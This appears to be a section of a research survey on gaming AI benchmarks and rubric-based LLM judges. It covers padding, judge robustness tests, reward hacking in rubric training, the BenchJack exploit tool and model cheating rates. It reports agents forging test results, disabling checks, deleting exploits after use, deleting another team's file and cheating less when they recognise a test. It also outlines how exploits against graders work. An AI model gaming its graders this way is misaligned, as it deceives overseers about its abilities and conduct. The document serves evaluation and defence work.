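The ProfBench test with a wordier GPT-5 suggested that extra length is less useful against a hidden rubric. BenGER offers weaker support. Nagl and colleagues found that leading models often wrote over 2,000 words and still got at most half marks for applying the law to the facts. But the researchers had searched for long answers with low marks, so the finding shows only that length doesn't guarantee a good score.

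When a benchmark publishes its rubric, as PRBench does, the advantage shifts to comparison. Comparison gives developers no list of criteria to train on, and the opponents improve over time. Nagl also cites research in which all-purpose phrases designed to fool a judge were less effective when the judge compared answers than when it scored them separately. Comparison is therefore safer for public tasks, provided that the benchmark controls for length. LMArena did this for Llama 4, and Artificial Analysis does it in its HealthBench scores.

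Side-by-side comparison also hides how serious a failure is, a weakness that a rubric with blockers avoids. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's on GDPval, they called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning it could cause serious harm if used. They found much of the rest acceptable but not as good as the professional's. The win rate counts each of these as a loss, with no difference between them. A new version of a model could therefore have fewer small flaws and just as many dangerous ones, and still rank higher.

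Some newer benchmarks use both methods. In AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, Artificial Analysis uses yes-or-no criteria to check whether the model found the right evidence and reached the right conclusion. It uses side-by-side comparisons to judge depth of analysis and presentation. It publishes the component scores as well as a combined rating, so readers can see whether a model is ahead on substance or presentation.

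Harvey used side-by-side comparison to improve a rubric. In its preference studies, experts' choice between two thorough legal answers often depended on whether one contained invented facts. Artificial Analysis and Harvey therefore added a check to their joint legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, that sets a task's main score to zero if the work contains a serious fabrication about the case. The check compares the work only with the documents in the case file, so an invented court ruling would pass it. The model would lose points for that ruling only if a rubric criterion happened to catch it.

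## Stress tests of rubric graders: damaged answers and models trained on the score

Researchers usually validate a rubric grader by comparing its verdicts on ordinary answers with those of experts. But a developer who wants a higher score may not submit ordinary answers. Two kinds of experiment test the grader harder. In one, researchers damage an answer and check whether its score falls. In the other, they train a model on the rubric score and check whether its answers really improve.

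### Damaged answers

*RubricRobustness*, a paper by Sharma, Kenstler and Liu at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested two grading systems: HealthBench, the medical benchmark whose scoring method PRBench adopted, and WildBench, which covers general questions. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu took answers that graders had already scored and reversed statements, removed parts of the answer, or added irrelevant text. A sound grader should lower the score after each of these changes.

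Reversing statements lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Each slope is probably the change in score, on a 0-to-1 scale, from reversing every sentence. If so, reversing half the sentences would lower a HealthBench answer's score by about 19 points out of 100.

Irrelevant text had much less effect. Often more than 35% of the sentences had to be affected before the score fell by a quarter. The plain-language summary of *RubricRobustness* makes the stronger claim that the graders often failed to penalise filler at all. Both descriptions can be right if graders ignore moderate padding and lower the score only when padding is heavy.

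*RubricAtlas* (2026), a study of long research reports, took 30 reports and deleted every passage that answered one particular question. The score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores for unrelated questions barely moved, so the drop reflected the missing content and not just the shorter length. Adding 40% irrelevant text or repeated paragraphs instead raised the average score by about one point at most, though with only 30 reports, the test could have missed an effect of up to about three points.

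Rubrics can also miss false claims added to an answer. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared original medical answers with copies that contained such claims. On HealthBench, questions with more criteria produced fewer ties between the original and the damaged copy, but the rubrics for those questions were no better overall at telling the two apart. This is compatible with the result for reversed statements, because reversing a statement that earned points removes those points, while a new false claim lowers the score only if a criterion covers it.

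*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of one criterion, rather than changing the answer, in each of 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The judge's verdict should then have flipped, but it did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. The judge probably based its verdicts partly on a general impression of the answer. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, though the researchers checked them by hand.

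### Why padding costs nothing

One HealthBench question comes from a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces three of the criteria, in paraphrase here:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Gives direct instructions for relieving the strain and improving posture | +9 |
| Suggests texting less and calling more | +6 |
| Does not advise seeking professional help if symptoms such as numbness develop | −5 |

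Suppose these criteria were the whole rubric. An answer that only explains some stretches gets 9 − 5 = 4 of 15 points, or 0.27. Adding a sentence about seeing a doctor if numbness develops raises the score to 9/15, or 0.60, and adding one about phone calls raises it to 1. If the model then adds three paragraphs on the history of the telephone, the score stays at 1 because no criterion covers them. Even the negative criterion rewards adding text, since it penalises an omission.

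If every criterion in a rubric gives points for including something, padding an answer can lower its score only if the judge overlooks something among the filler. A more accurate judge therefore doesn't help penalize padding.

Real rubrics are slightly less one-sided than this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort rubric criteria by what they check. On HealthBench, 76.1% of the weight is for things the answer should contain, and 22.5% is for errors or things it should avoid. In a set of model-written rubrics that developers use for training, the split is 90.2% to 8.6%. The imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert can list what a good answer should contain but not every way it could be wrong or tedious.

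### The advantage of longer answers

Irrelevant filler doesn't usually gain points either. Extra text pays when it is close enough to the subject to meet another criterion. Health benchmarks now correct for this. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula that OpenAI introduced with a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional:

adjusted score = score − *c* × (length in characters − 2,000)

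For HealthBench Professional, *c* is 0.0000294, so every 500 characters beyond 2,000 lower the score by about 1.5 points out of 100. For HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of the original benchmark, the report uses 0.0000784, which lowers the score by about 4 points per 500 characters.

Correcting for length can change which model leads. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B wrote about 4,100 characters per answer and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,700. After adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol 41.2. Reversing the formula gives unadjusted scores of about 41.7 and 38.9, so KMed-31B was slightly ahead before the correction. *MeditronFO* shows a similar effect within one family of models. Medical training raised a 70-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points, but it also lengthened the answers from 3,250 to 5,061 characters, and the gain after adjustment was 4.6 points.

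A fixed penalty for length is crude because some questions need long answers, and the right size for the penalty is uncertain. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimated the effect of length by telling two models to answer concisely, normally or in detail. Adjusting ten models' scores by that estimate left the same model in first place but changed which came second. According to the paper, the adjustment doesn't fully remove the influence of length, partly because detailed answers contain more content as well as more words.

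A published penalty also gives developers something new to tune for. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical system built from several agents and told to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters because HealthBench Professional penalises longer answers. Its average answer length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. Many readers would welcome the shorter answers, even though the change was tuned to the grader.

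Answer length affects grades less when the rubric contains the official answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive model configurations grade open-ended exam questions and found no evidence that they preferred longer answers. Nearly all of the rubric's benefit came from the official answer. Including one suits exams better than medical or legal advice, which rarely has a single official answer.

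### RAND's tests of automated graders

RAND, a US research organisation, published two studies of LLM judges in 2026. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared ways of presenting a rubric to a judge. They measured the average distance between the judge's score and the experts', as a percentage of the scale. These are the errors for GPT-4.1:

| Method | Student essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering agents |
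|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole rubric in one request | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| A model splits the rubric into weighted sub-criteria | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| One request per listed item | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| A model rewrites the rubric | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| A program optimises the instructions | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

Dev and colleagues recommend putting the whole rubric in one request. On essays and biology answers, the differences between the better methods are within the margin of error. The more elaborate methods failed badly on the harmful requests, possibly because two of them relied on model-written examples that didn't resemble the real answers.

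The recommendation seems to contradict Rao and Callison-Burch, who favour a separate request for each criterion. But smaller judges did better on the biology answers with one request per item. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8%. The five judges were also old and mostly from OpenAI. Results for the splitting method are weak evidence about criteria that experts write themselves, because a model did the splitting and a program set the weights.

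None of this tested resistance to gaming. RAND's other study, *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), came closer by making some changes to answers that should affect the grade and others that shouldn't. No judge was reliable throughout. Changes to layout, such as blank lines or extra spaces, generally reduced reliability more than paraphrasing did. Judges were steadier with yes-or-no verdicts than with essay grades from 1 to 6, which gives some support to PRBench's binary criteria.

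One test used records of agents' actions that had been edited to violate the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations, and three other judges caught 14 each. Most of the other tests used only ten answers, so a single mistake changed a judge's result by ten percentage points. These tests are a good model for benchmark makers to use on their own judges, but the samples are too small to rank these four.

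### The constant reply

The best-known attack on LLM judges comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each answer with a reference model's, it achieved a win rate of 86.5%, even after the benchmark corrected for length. The researchers designed the text to imitate the structure of the judge's instructions, so that the judge misread what it was comparing.

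Some later graders include tests for this kind of attack. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), on marking students' short answers, includes null models among its robustness tests. ExpertCrowd-SWE uses comment-only patches for the same purpose, and Nagl's safeguards use blank answers. These checks are easy to run, and any benchmark with an LLM judge should include them. Passing them is only a minimum requirement, so *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) separately tests whether a judge is useful. In one of its studies, the judges passed every check with cloned answers but failed both strict tests of usefulness.

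A rubric makes the attack harder because the judge has to look for particular content, but it doesn't rule the attack out. In the tests Nagl cites, hidden instructions succeeded against rubric graders.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Nobody has to design an attack by hand if training can find one. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from their scores, first worked best in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to subjects such as medicine by using rubric scores as the reward. A common version works like this:

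1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 16.
2. An LLM judge checks each answer against the rubric. The weighted share of criteria met is the reward.
3. A program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation.
4. The program adjusts the model to make answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

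Suppose the model writes four answers to the tenant's question from the start of the report. Three score 0.26, and one scores 0.58 because it adds a sentence about an itemised list. The average is 0.34 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the answer with the extra sentence gets +1.7 and the others get −0.6. Training on these values makes the model more likely to add such sentences. The model never sees the rubric, but over thousands of questions it learns what rubrics tend to reward.

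A model trained on rubric scores will learn bad criteria as readily as good ones. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a model trained on negated medical criteria scored 4.3 on a HealthBench sample, while one trained on ambiguously worded criteria scored 43.7. The judge in that experiment must have followed the criteria, unlike the judge that usually kept its verdict when a criterion was reversed.

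Training on good rubrics can raise scores substantially. *RubricHub* (2026) describes about 110,000 model-written rubrics for training. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with them scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5. It would be surprising if such a small model gave better medical advice than GPT-5, which raises the question of whether its advice improved along with its score.

### When scores rise and answers get worse

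Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, tested this with medical and scientific questions from RubricHub. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice on each subject, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. One leading model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then graded the answers against the same rubrics. Training did not use their scores.

The researchers calculated the weighted share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge since the previous check that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the model's new gains therefore came from the judge's mistakes. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

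HealthBench, which was not part of the training, showed the same split. The score of the model with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3, then slipped to 27.7 as training continued. With the stronger judge, it reached 31.9 and stayed near there. (The paper says that the weak-judge model lost 25% of its gain, but its own figures give 19%.)

The two training judges performed similarly on ordinary answers. Measured against medical experts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.763 and GPT-OSS-120B 0.802. A gap that would seem minor in a benchmark's validation table was enough to change the outcome of training, because training kept pushing the model toward the criteria on which the judge was lenient.

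The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36.0% of them, the judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted something related to what the criterion required but not the same. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Clearer criteria should therefore help both judges, and existing criteria have room for improvement. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used a language model to check HealthBench Professional and flagged 29.6% of its criteria for bundling several demands. According to the study, such rates depend heavily on the model doing the checking.

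In *Rubric Dropout*, also from Scale AI, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence with newer models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. On HealthBench Hard, both scores rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. If Claude were merely a stricter judge, its scores would be lower throughout, but they wouldn't fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

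Late in training, the model's answers were mostly templates of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Every science answer from this stage ran to the maximum length.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to study how models exploit them. Because the researchers know the biases in advance, they don't have to infer them from the answers and can see when a model starts to exploit them.

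### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

Even the stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three outside judges compare the medical model's answers before and after training. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change on RubricHub questions | Change on HealthBench |
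|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the RubricHub questions, the model's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of criteria it met for including something rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but it did slightly worse on criteria for avoiding something. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The longer answers contained more false claims because they made more claims overall, but meeting more of the criteria for including something was not associated with a higher share of false claims.

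However, the instructions for the comparison without a rubric told judges to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which probably made the overall decline look larger. No doctors took part in this comparison, and the lawyers in the earlier experiment tended to favour longer answers. The lower ratings for correctness and relevance are harder to dismiss, because all three judges agreed on the direction.

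Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics, and its average answer shrank from 683 tokens to 364. With physicians' own rubrics as the reward, the average was 425. The researchers note that short answers can still rely on shortcuts, but the result shows that padding depends on the rubrics, the judge and the starting model.

### Which remedies worked

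Changing the judge has the best evidence behind it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the stronger judge sharply reduced exploitation. It also roughly halved the decline in overall quality in medicine and reduced the decline in science even more. The obstacle is cost, because the training judge has to grade every attempt, and Yang and colleagues report that their outside judge costs 20 times as much.

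The paper's remedy, rubric dropout, adds almost no overhead. Each training step leaves out a random part of the rubric, so the model can't rely on any one criterion to reward a template. The grader scores all answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison fair. With half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training rose from 28.2 to 30.1 on HealthBench Hard, and its science score rose from 50.4 to 57.4.

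Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria test for the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping them together raises that to 50%, and this version worked better at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most made results worse, with a medical score of 27.0 late in training. It may have concentrated training on the criteria the model was already learning to exploit.

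Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Without dropout, the medical model's best score was 31.2, above the average late in training with dropout, so stopping at the right time would have worked about as well. Choosing when to stop requires a signal other than the training reward, which keeps rising. Occasional grading by a stronger judge is one option. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. That likelihood stopped rising within 100 steps of the point where the outside judges' score peaked.

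Negative criteria are the obvious way to counter padding, but the evidence that they work is only indirect. Quality fell less on HealthBench, which gives more weight to errors and things to avoid, than on RubricHub, but the questions also differed. Mahmoud and colleagues leave a controlled test to future work. They also cite research on revising rubrics during training, because a fixed rubric can't account in advance for the habits a model will develop, but they don't compare revised and fixed rubrics in their own experiments.

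*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training begins. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), which tested model-written rubrics with adversarial answers to impossible tasks, suggests why this is worthwhile. On a hard set of 45 tasks, rubrics by Claude Opus rewarded a bad answer 63.3% of the time, and those by Claude Sonnet and Haiku did so more than 80% of the time. Reference rubrics that followed the known facts of each task never rewarded one. Changing the judge did not change which rubrics failed, so a better judge would not fix the problem on such tasks, though that check included only ten failures.

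### What public rubrics give away

A developer can train a model on PRBench's public rubrics, as Yin and colleagues did, but training on rubrics from outside a benchmark can also raise scores. Training on RubricHub's rubrics, which were separate from HealthBench's, raised HealthBench scores.

A model that can read the rubric during the test has an even bigger advantage. While checking their methods, Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the untrained medical model's instructions, and its score from the outside judges rose from 0.25 to 0.75. Training with the weak judge had raised it to 0.38 at best, a gain about a quarter as large. An agent that found PRBench's rubrics online could gain in the same way.

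To tell whether a model has improved generally or only adapted to the grader, a researcher could first score its answers with a different judge. If the gain disappears, the model had learned the old judge's mistakes. Adjusting for length would show how much of the gain came from longer answers. Testing the model on new questions with new rubrics would reveal memorised answers and habits that suit only the old rubrics.

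A model could pass all three checks and still not give better advice. On HealthBench, the score of the model trained with the stronger judge rose from 21.2 to 30.8, on questions and physician-written rubrics it had not trained on. But the outside judges, working without a rubric, rated its answers slightly lower overall. The model had apparently learned something other than quality that raises scores across rubrics. Experts could detect this by comparing answers of similar length without the rubric. They would need to check only a sample, mainly from models whose scores have risen unusually fast.

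## BenchJack: an automated search for ways to cheat a benchmark

The experiments in the previous section tested whether a grader can tell a good answer from a bad one. An agent can sometimes also raise its score by running commands that reach the grading software. BenchJack is an automated tool that looks for such vulnerabilities before a model can exploit them. Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built it and used it to attack ten well-known benchmarks.

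### Treating a benchmark as software under attack

Wang and colleagues observe that agents tend to take the easiest route to a high score, whether by solving the task or by cheating. They conclude that designers should secure a benchmark the way engineers secure a public website, by assuming that anything from outside may be hostile and looking for weak points first.

The usual alternative is to check the logs after a test and discard the runs in which the agent cheated. This catches cheating only after it has happened, and the checking has to be repeated for every test. It also misses some cases, and Wang and colleagues cite one that Anthropic documented in 2026, in which a model deleted its exploit after using it.

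Vaid found another reason not to rely on catching cheats afterwards. In experiments with 20,111 agents, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. If agents can see each other's work, one exploitable flaw can therefore affect many runs, and rejecting the first cheat doesn't stop all the others.

SWE-bench, for example, runs its tests in the same container as the agent's patch. The grader first restores the official test files, but it leaves other files that the patch added. Wang and colleagues showed that nine lines of code in such a file can make every test report a pass, even if the bug is still there.

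### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues derived eight classes of flaw from past incidents of cheating. The last column shows how many of the ten benchmarks they attacked had a main exploit that the flaw made possible. Some benchmarks count toward two classes.

| Class | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | The agent works in the same environment as the grader and can change what the grader uses | 4 |
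| Reachable answers | The reference answers are in a place the agent can read | 2 |
| Running the agent's input | The grader executes text from the agent as if it were part of its own program | 2 |
| Unprotected LLM judge | Nothing separates the agent's answer from the judge's instructions | 0 |
| Weak matching | A loose text comparison accepts an answer that merely contains the right word or number | 1 |
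| Gaps in the scoring logic | Part of the scoring program skips a check or treats an error as a pass | 1 |
| Reliance on the agent's output | The grader accepts results or reports that the agent could have written | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers the task doesn't require, such as administrator rights | 0 |

The classes of flaw overlap. The paper lists reliance on the agent's output as SWE-bench Verified's main flaw, but also uses the benchmark as the example of missing isolation. Some flaws are harmless until they combine with others. Internet access, for instance, helps a cheating agent only if there is something useful online.

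The team also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers, such as whether the grader runs outside the agent's container and whether an agent that submits nothing scores above zero on any task.

### From reading the code to a working exploit

Going through 30 questions by hand takes time, and each new version of a benchmark needs a fresh check. BenchJack gives the job to a coding agent, which was Claude Code in the experiments, and takes it through three stages:

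1. **Map the evaluation.** The agent reads the benchmark's code, finds the programs that run and score the tasks, and lists the tasks. It marks every point where something from the model under test reaches the grader.
2. **Scan for flaws.** It checks for each of the eight classes and records where a suspected flaw is, how serious it looks and which tasks it affects. Ordinary code-scanning programs help, but they are poor at finding errors of logic.
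3. **Build a demonstration.** It writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without solving anything, then runs and improves it. In a second pass, it checks the program against the rules and records only the tasks on which the exploit worked.

The third stage matters most, because a suspected flaw is hard to confirm by argument but a score is easy to check.

The rules keep the demonstration realistic, since BenchJack could otherwise "break" any benchmark by editing the final score. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and use the benchmark's standard agent, or a minimal one if there is none. It can't change the benchmark before the test begins, use memorised answers, or depend on a setup mistake by the operator. It may use only information and actions that would be available to a model during the test.

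### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

Six of the ten benchmarks cover programming or command-line work: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, MLE-Bench and Terminal-Bench. OSWorld tests desktop computer use, WebArena tests website use, NetArena tests network management, and AgentBench mixes several kinds of task. BenchJack scored near-perfectly on nine of the ten without solving any tasks. It stayed below 90% on AgentBench because the tasks there vary so much, although its exploit worked on every task in the database section.

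When a benchmark is expensive to run, BenchJack can try its exploit on a sample of tasks instead of all of them, so some of the near-perfect figures may involve extrapolation. This seems a small concern, since the main exploits attacked parts of the grader that almost all the tasks share.

The tool also reported 219 separate flaws, but this count is less informative. Most of the flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. A single benchmark-wide flaw can be enough for a perfect score, while dozens of single-task flaws hardly change the score. The count also includes flaws that the scan flagged but no exploit confirmed.

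The results provide little evidence about rubric graders. Of the ten benchmarks, only WebArena is listed as using an LLM judge, and only for some of its checks. Flaws in judges were among the least serious that BenchJack found, although hidden instructions often fooled rubric graders in the tests that Nagl cites. Wang and colleagues prefer scoring by fixed rules, which avoids flaws in the judge by removing it, but most legal advice can't be scored that way. For benchmarks like PRBench, the checklist's advice on judges is more useful. It includes marking clearly where the answer begins and ends, removing text that looks like an instruction, and checking the judge's scores against simple rules where possible.

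### Attack, repair and attack again

BenchJack can also help repair benchmarks. After a successful attack, a second coding agent studies the exploit and changes the benchmark to block it. BenchJack then attacks the repaired version. This cycle repeats until BenchJack finds no new exploit or the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. These are the results for seven of the benchmarks:

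| Benchmark | Tasks still hackable after the first repair | Share |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 52 of 812 | 6% |
| OSWorld | 29 of 369 | 8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 171 of 731 | 23% |
| NetArena | 3,487 of 5,030 | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 228 of 241 | 95% |

(For Terminal-Bench, the paper gives 89 tasks in the original audit and 241 here.)

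The first three benchmarks in the table and AgentBench had more secure designs, and the researchers continued with these four for three rounds. The share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

The others could not be repaired this way because of where the grading happens. Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of a lasting repair was whether the grader's data comes from a process, user account or container the agent doesn't control. If the agent and the grader share an environment, each new safeguard is another file the agent can alter or avoid.

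On Terminal-Bench, for example, the repair put the test results between secret random codes so that the agent could not forge a report from outside. But the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, so it could replace a program that the grader used to run them. False results then appeared between the genuine codes. On SWE-bench Verified, the repair banned patches that touched certain files, and the next exploit used files that weren't on the list. The lasting solution is to run the tests in a fresh, separate container that the agent has never had access to, which means rebuilding part of the benchmark.

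A benchmark's average hack rate can hide which tasks are vulnerable. After the first repair, 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were hackable, but all 171 of them came from Python projects. The exploit worked on about 64% of the Python tasks and none of the 465 tasks in other languages.

The figure of under 10% counts only the tasks for which BenchJack found an exploit, and a stronger attacker might find more. Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles. A repair can also make a benchmark reject honest work. The banned files on SWE-bench Verified include common configuration files, which a genuine fix might need to change. The share of hackable tasks would not reveal this problem, so a benchmark's owner should rerun the reference solutions after every repair.

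BenchJack is public, so a developer who wants to cheat can use it too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and urge benchmark owners to find and fix flaws in their benchmarks early.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Before BenchJack, Zhu, Jin and colleagues checked ten benchmarks by hand using their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in 2025. The checklist mainly covers task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure, and outcome validity, which means that a passing score indicates success. They found faults that could distort measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, enough to turn a true success rate of 20% into a score of 40%. TAU-bench, for example, counted some empty responses as successes.

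This checklist covers more than BenchJack does. A person checking whether a task measures the right ability may notice a misleading description or tests that check the wrong thing, even if nobody could exploit the fault. BenchJack mostly addresses outcome validity, and only the flaws in it that an attacker can exploit. But it is faster, can run again after every change, and produces a working exploit that a benchmark's owner can't dismiss as a matter of opinion. The two methods work best when people first check what the tasks measure and BenchJack then attacks the grader.

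### Whether ranked models use such exploits

Wang and colleagues concede that a possible exploit doesn't show that any model on a leaderboard used it. They did not look for their exploits in ordinary test runs, and they accept that some might be hard for a model to devise. BenchJack also studies the grader's code in advance, while a model being tested must usually discover the weakness as it works.

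Gui's November 2026 experiment is strong evidence that models at least look for ways to cheat, since nearly every model searched for answers that the environment did not contain. Some inspected the database where Git stores a project's history, or looked for a newer copy of the program or for hidden tests. The models differed in how often they tried and how far they went. These attempts could not raise their scores, but similar attempts would have done so on a benchmark with reachable answers.

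However, Gui's models were looking for answers, while most of BenchJack's exploits forge results. Other sources provide evidence that models also attack graders. Hamin and Edelman found agents that disabled the checks inside tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the July 2026 break-out from a cybersecurity benchmark, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

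Blocking one way of cheating can push models towards another. In the audit by Kouremetis, 37.1% of passes under the ordinary instructions involved cheating, and only one of the 22 models never cheated. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, which is where BenchJack finds flaws.

A direct test would give a model a task with a known flaw and check whether the model exploits it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this by planting detectable cheats in Terminal-Bench tasks, so a program can count how often models use them without a person or an LLM judge interpreting the logs. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also offers agents shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a scoring function. The 13 models it tested took these shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases, but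 the models it names, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

More recent rates come from the cheating test in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, published on 1 December 2026, which covers 20 models. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that Faisal reports.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
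| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. Newer models also did better than older ones from the same company, as with Opus 5.5 and Opus 5. The margins of error are wide, though. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, which makes its gap to GPT-6.2 Astra uncertain, but not its gap to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

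Its definition of cheating covers more than raising a benchmark score, and includes bad conduct of a different kind from forging a test result. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using.

The rates also depend on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models tasks designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two had tied in Gray Swan's test. In one of the environments, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark reduced its cheating from 34% to 7%, while telling the older Fable 5.1 the same thing reduced its cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

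If the pattern holds, a model that behaves well because it recognises a test will have a score less inflated by cheating, but its conduct in the test will be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real work. Fable 5.2 may avoid only the obvious traps, however. It still cheated on a Terminal-Bench 4 task that had unplanned weaknesses, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. Planted cheats like Efroni's could therefore underestimate how often such a model exploits accidental flaws.

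Low rates make BenchJack's results less alarming for some models and more important for comparisons between them. A rough upper limit on the inflation of a score is

inflation ≤ share of tasks that are hackable × share of those tasks on which the model cheats

If every task were hackable and models cheated at Gray Swan's rates, cheating could add at most about 4 points to Opus 5.5's score and 51 to Grok 4.7's. If repairs left only 10% of the tasks hackable, the limits would be 0.4 and 5 points. The real inflation would be smaller, because models also cheat on tasks they could have solved, as IQuest-Coder-V1 apparently did. The calculation covers only unprompted cheating. A developer who deliberately trained a model to exploit a flaw could get much closer to the limit that BenchJack demonstrates.

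### What an attack on the grader cannot find

BenchJack's rules exclude memorised answers, so a benchmark could pass the audit even if all its solutions were in every model's training data. The tool also cannot detect selective reporting, which takes place outside the grader. For example, examining Chatbot Arena's code would not have shown that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models.

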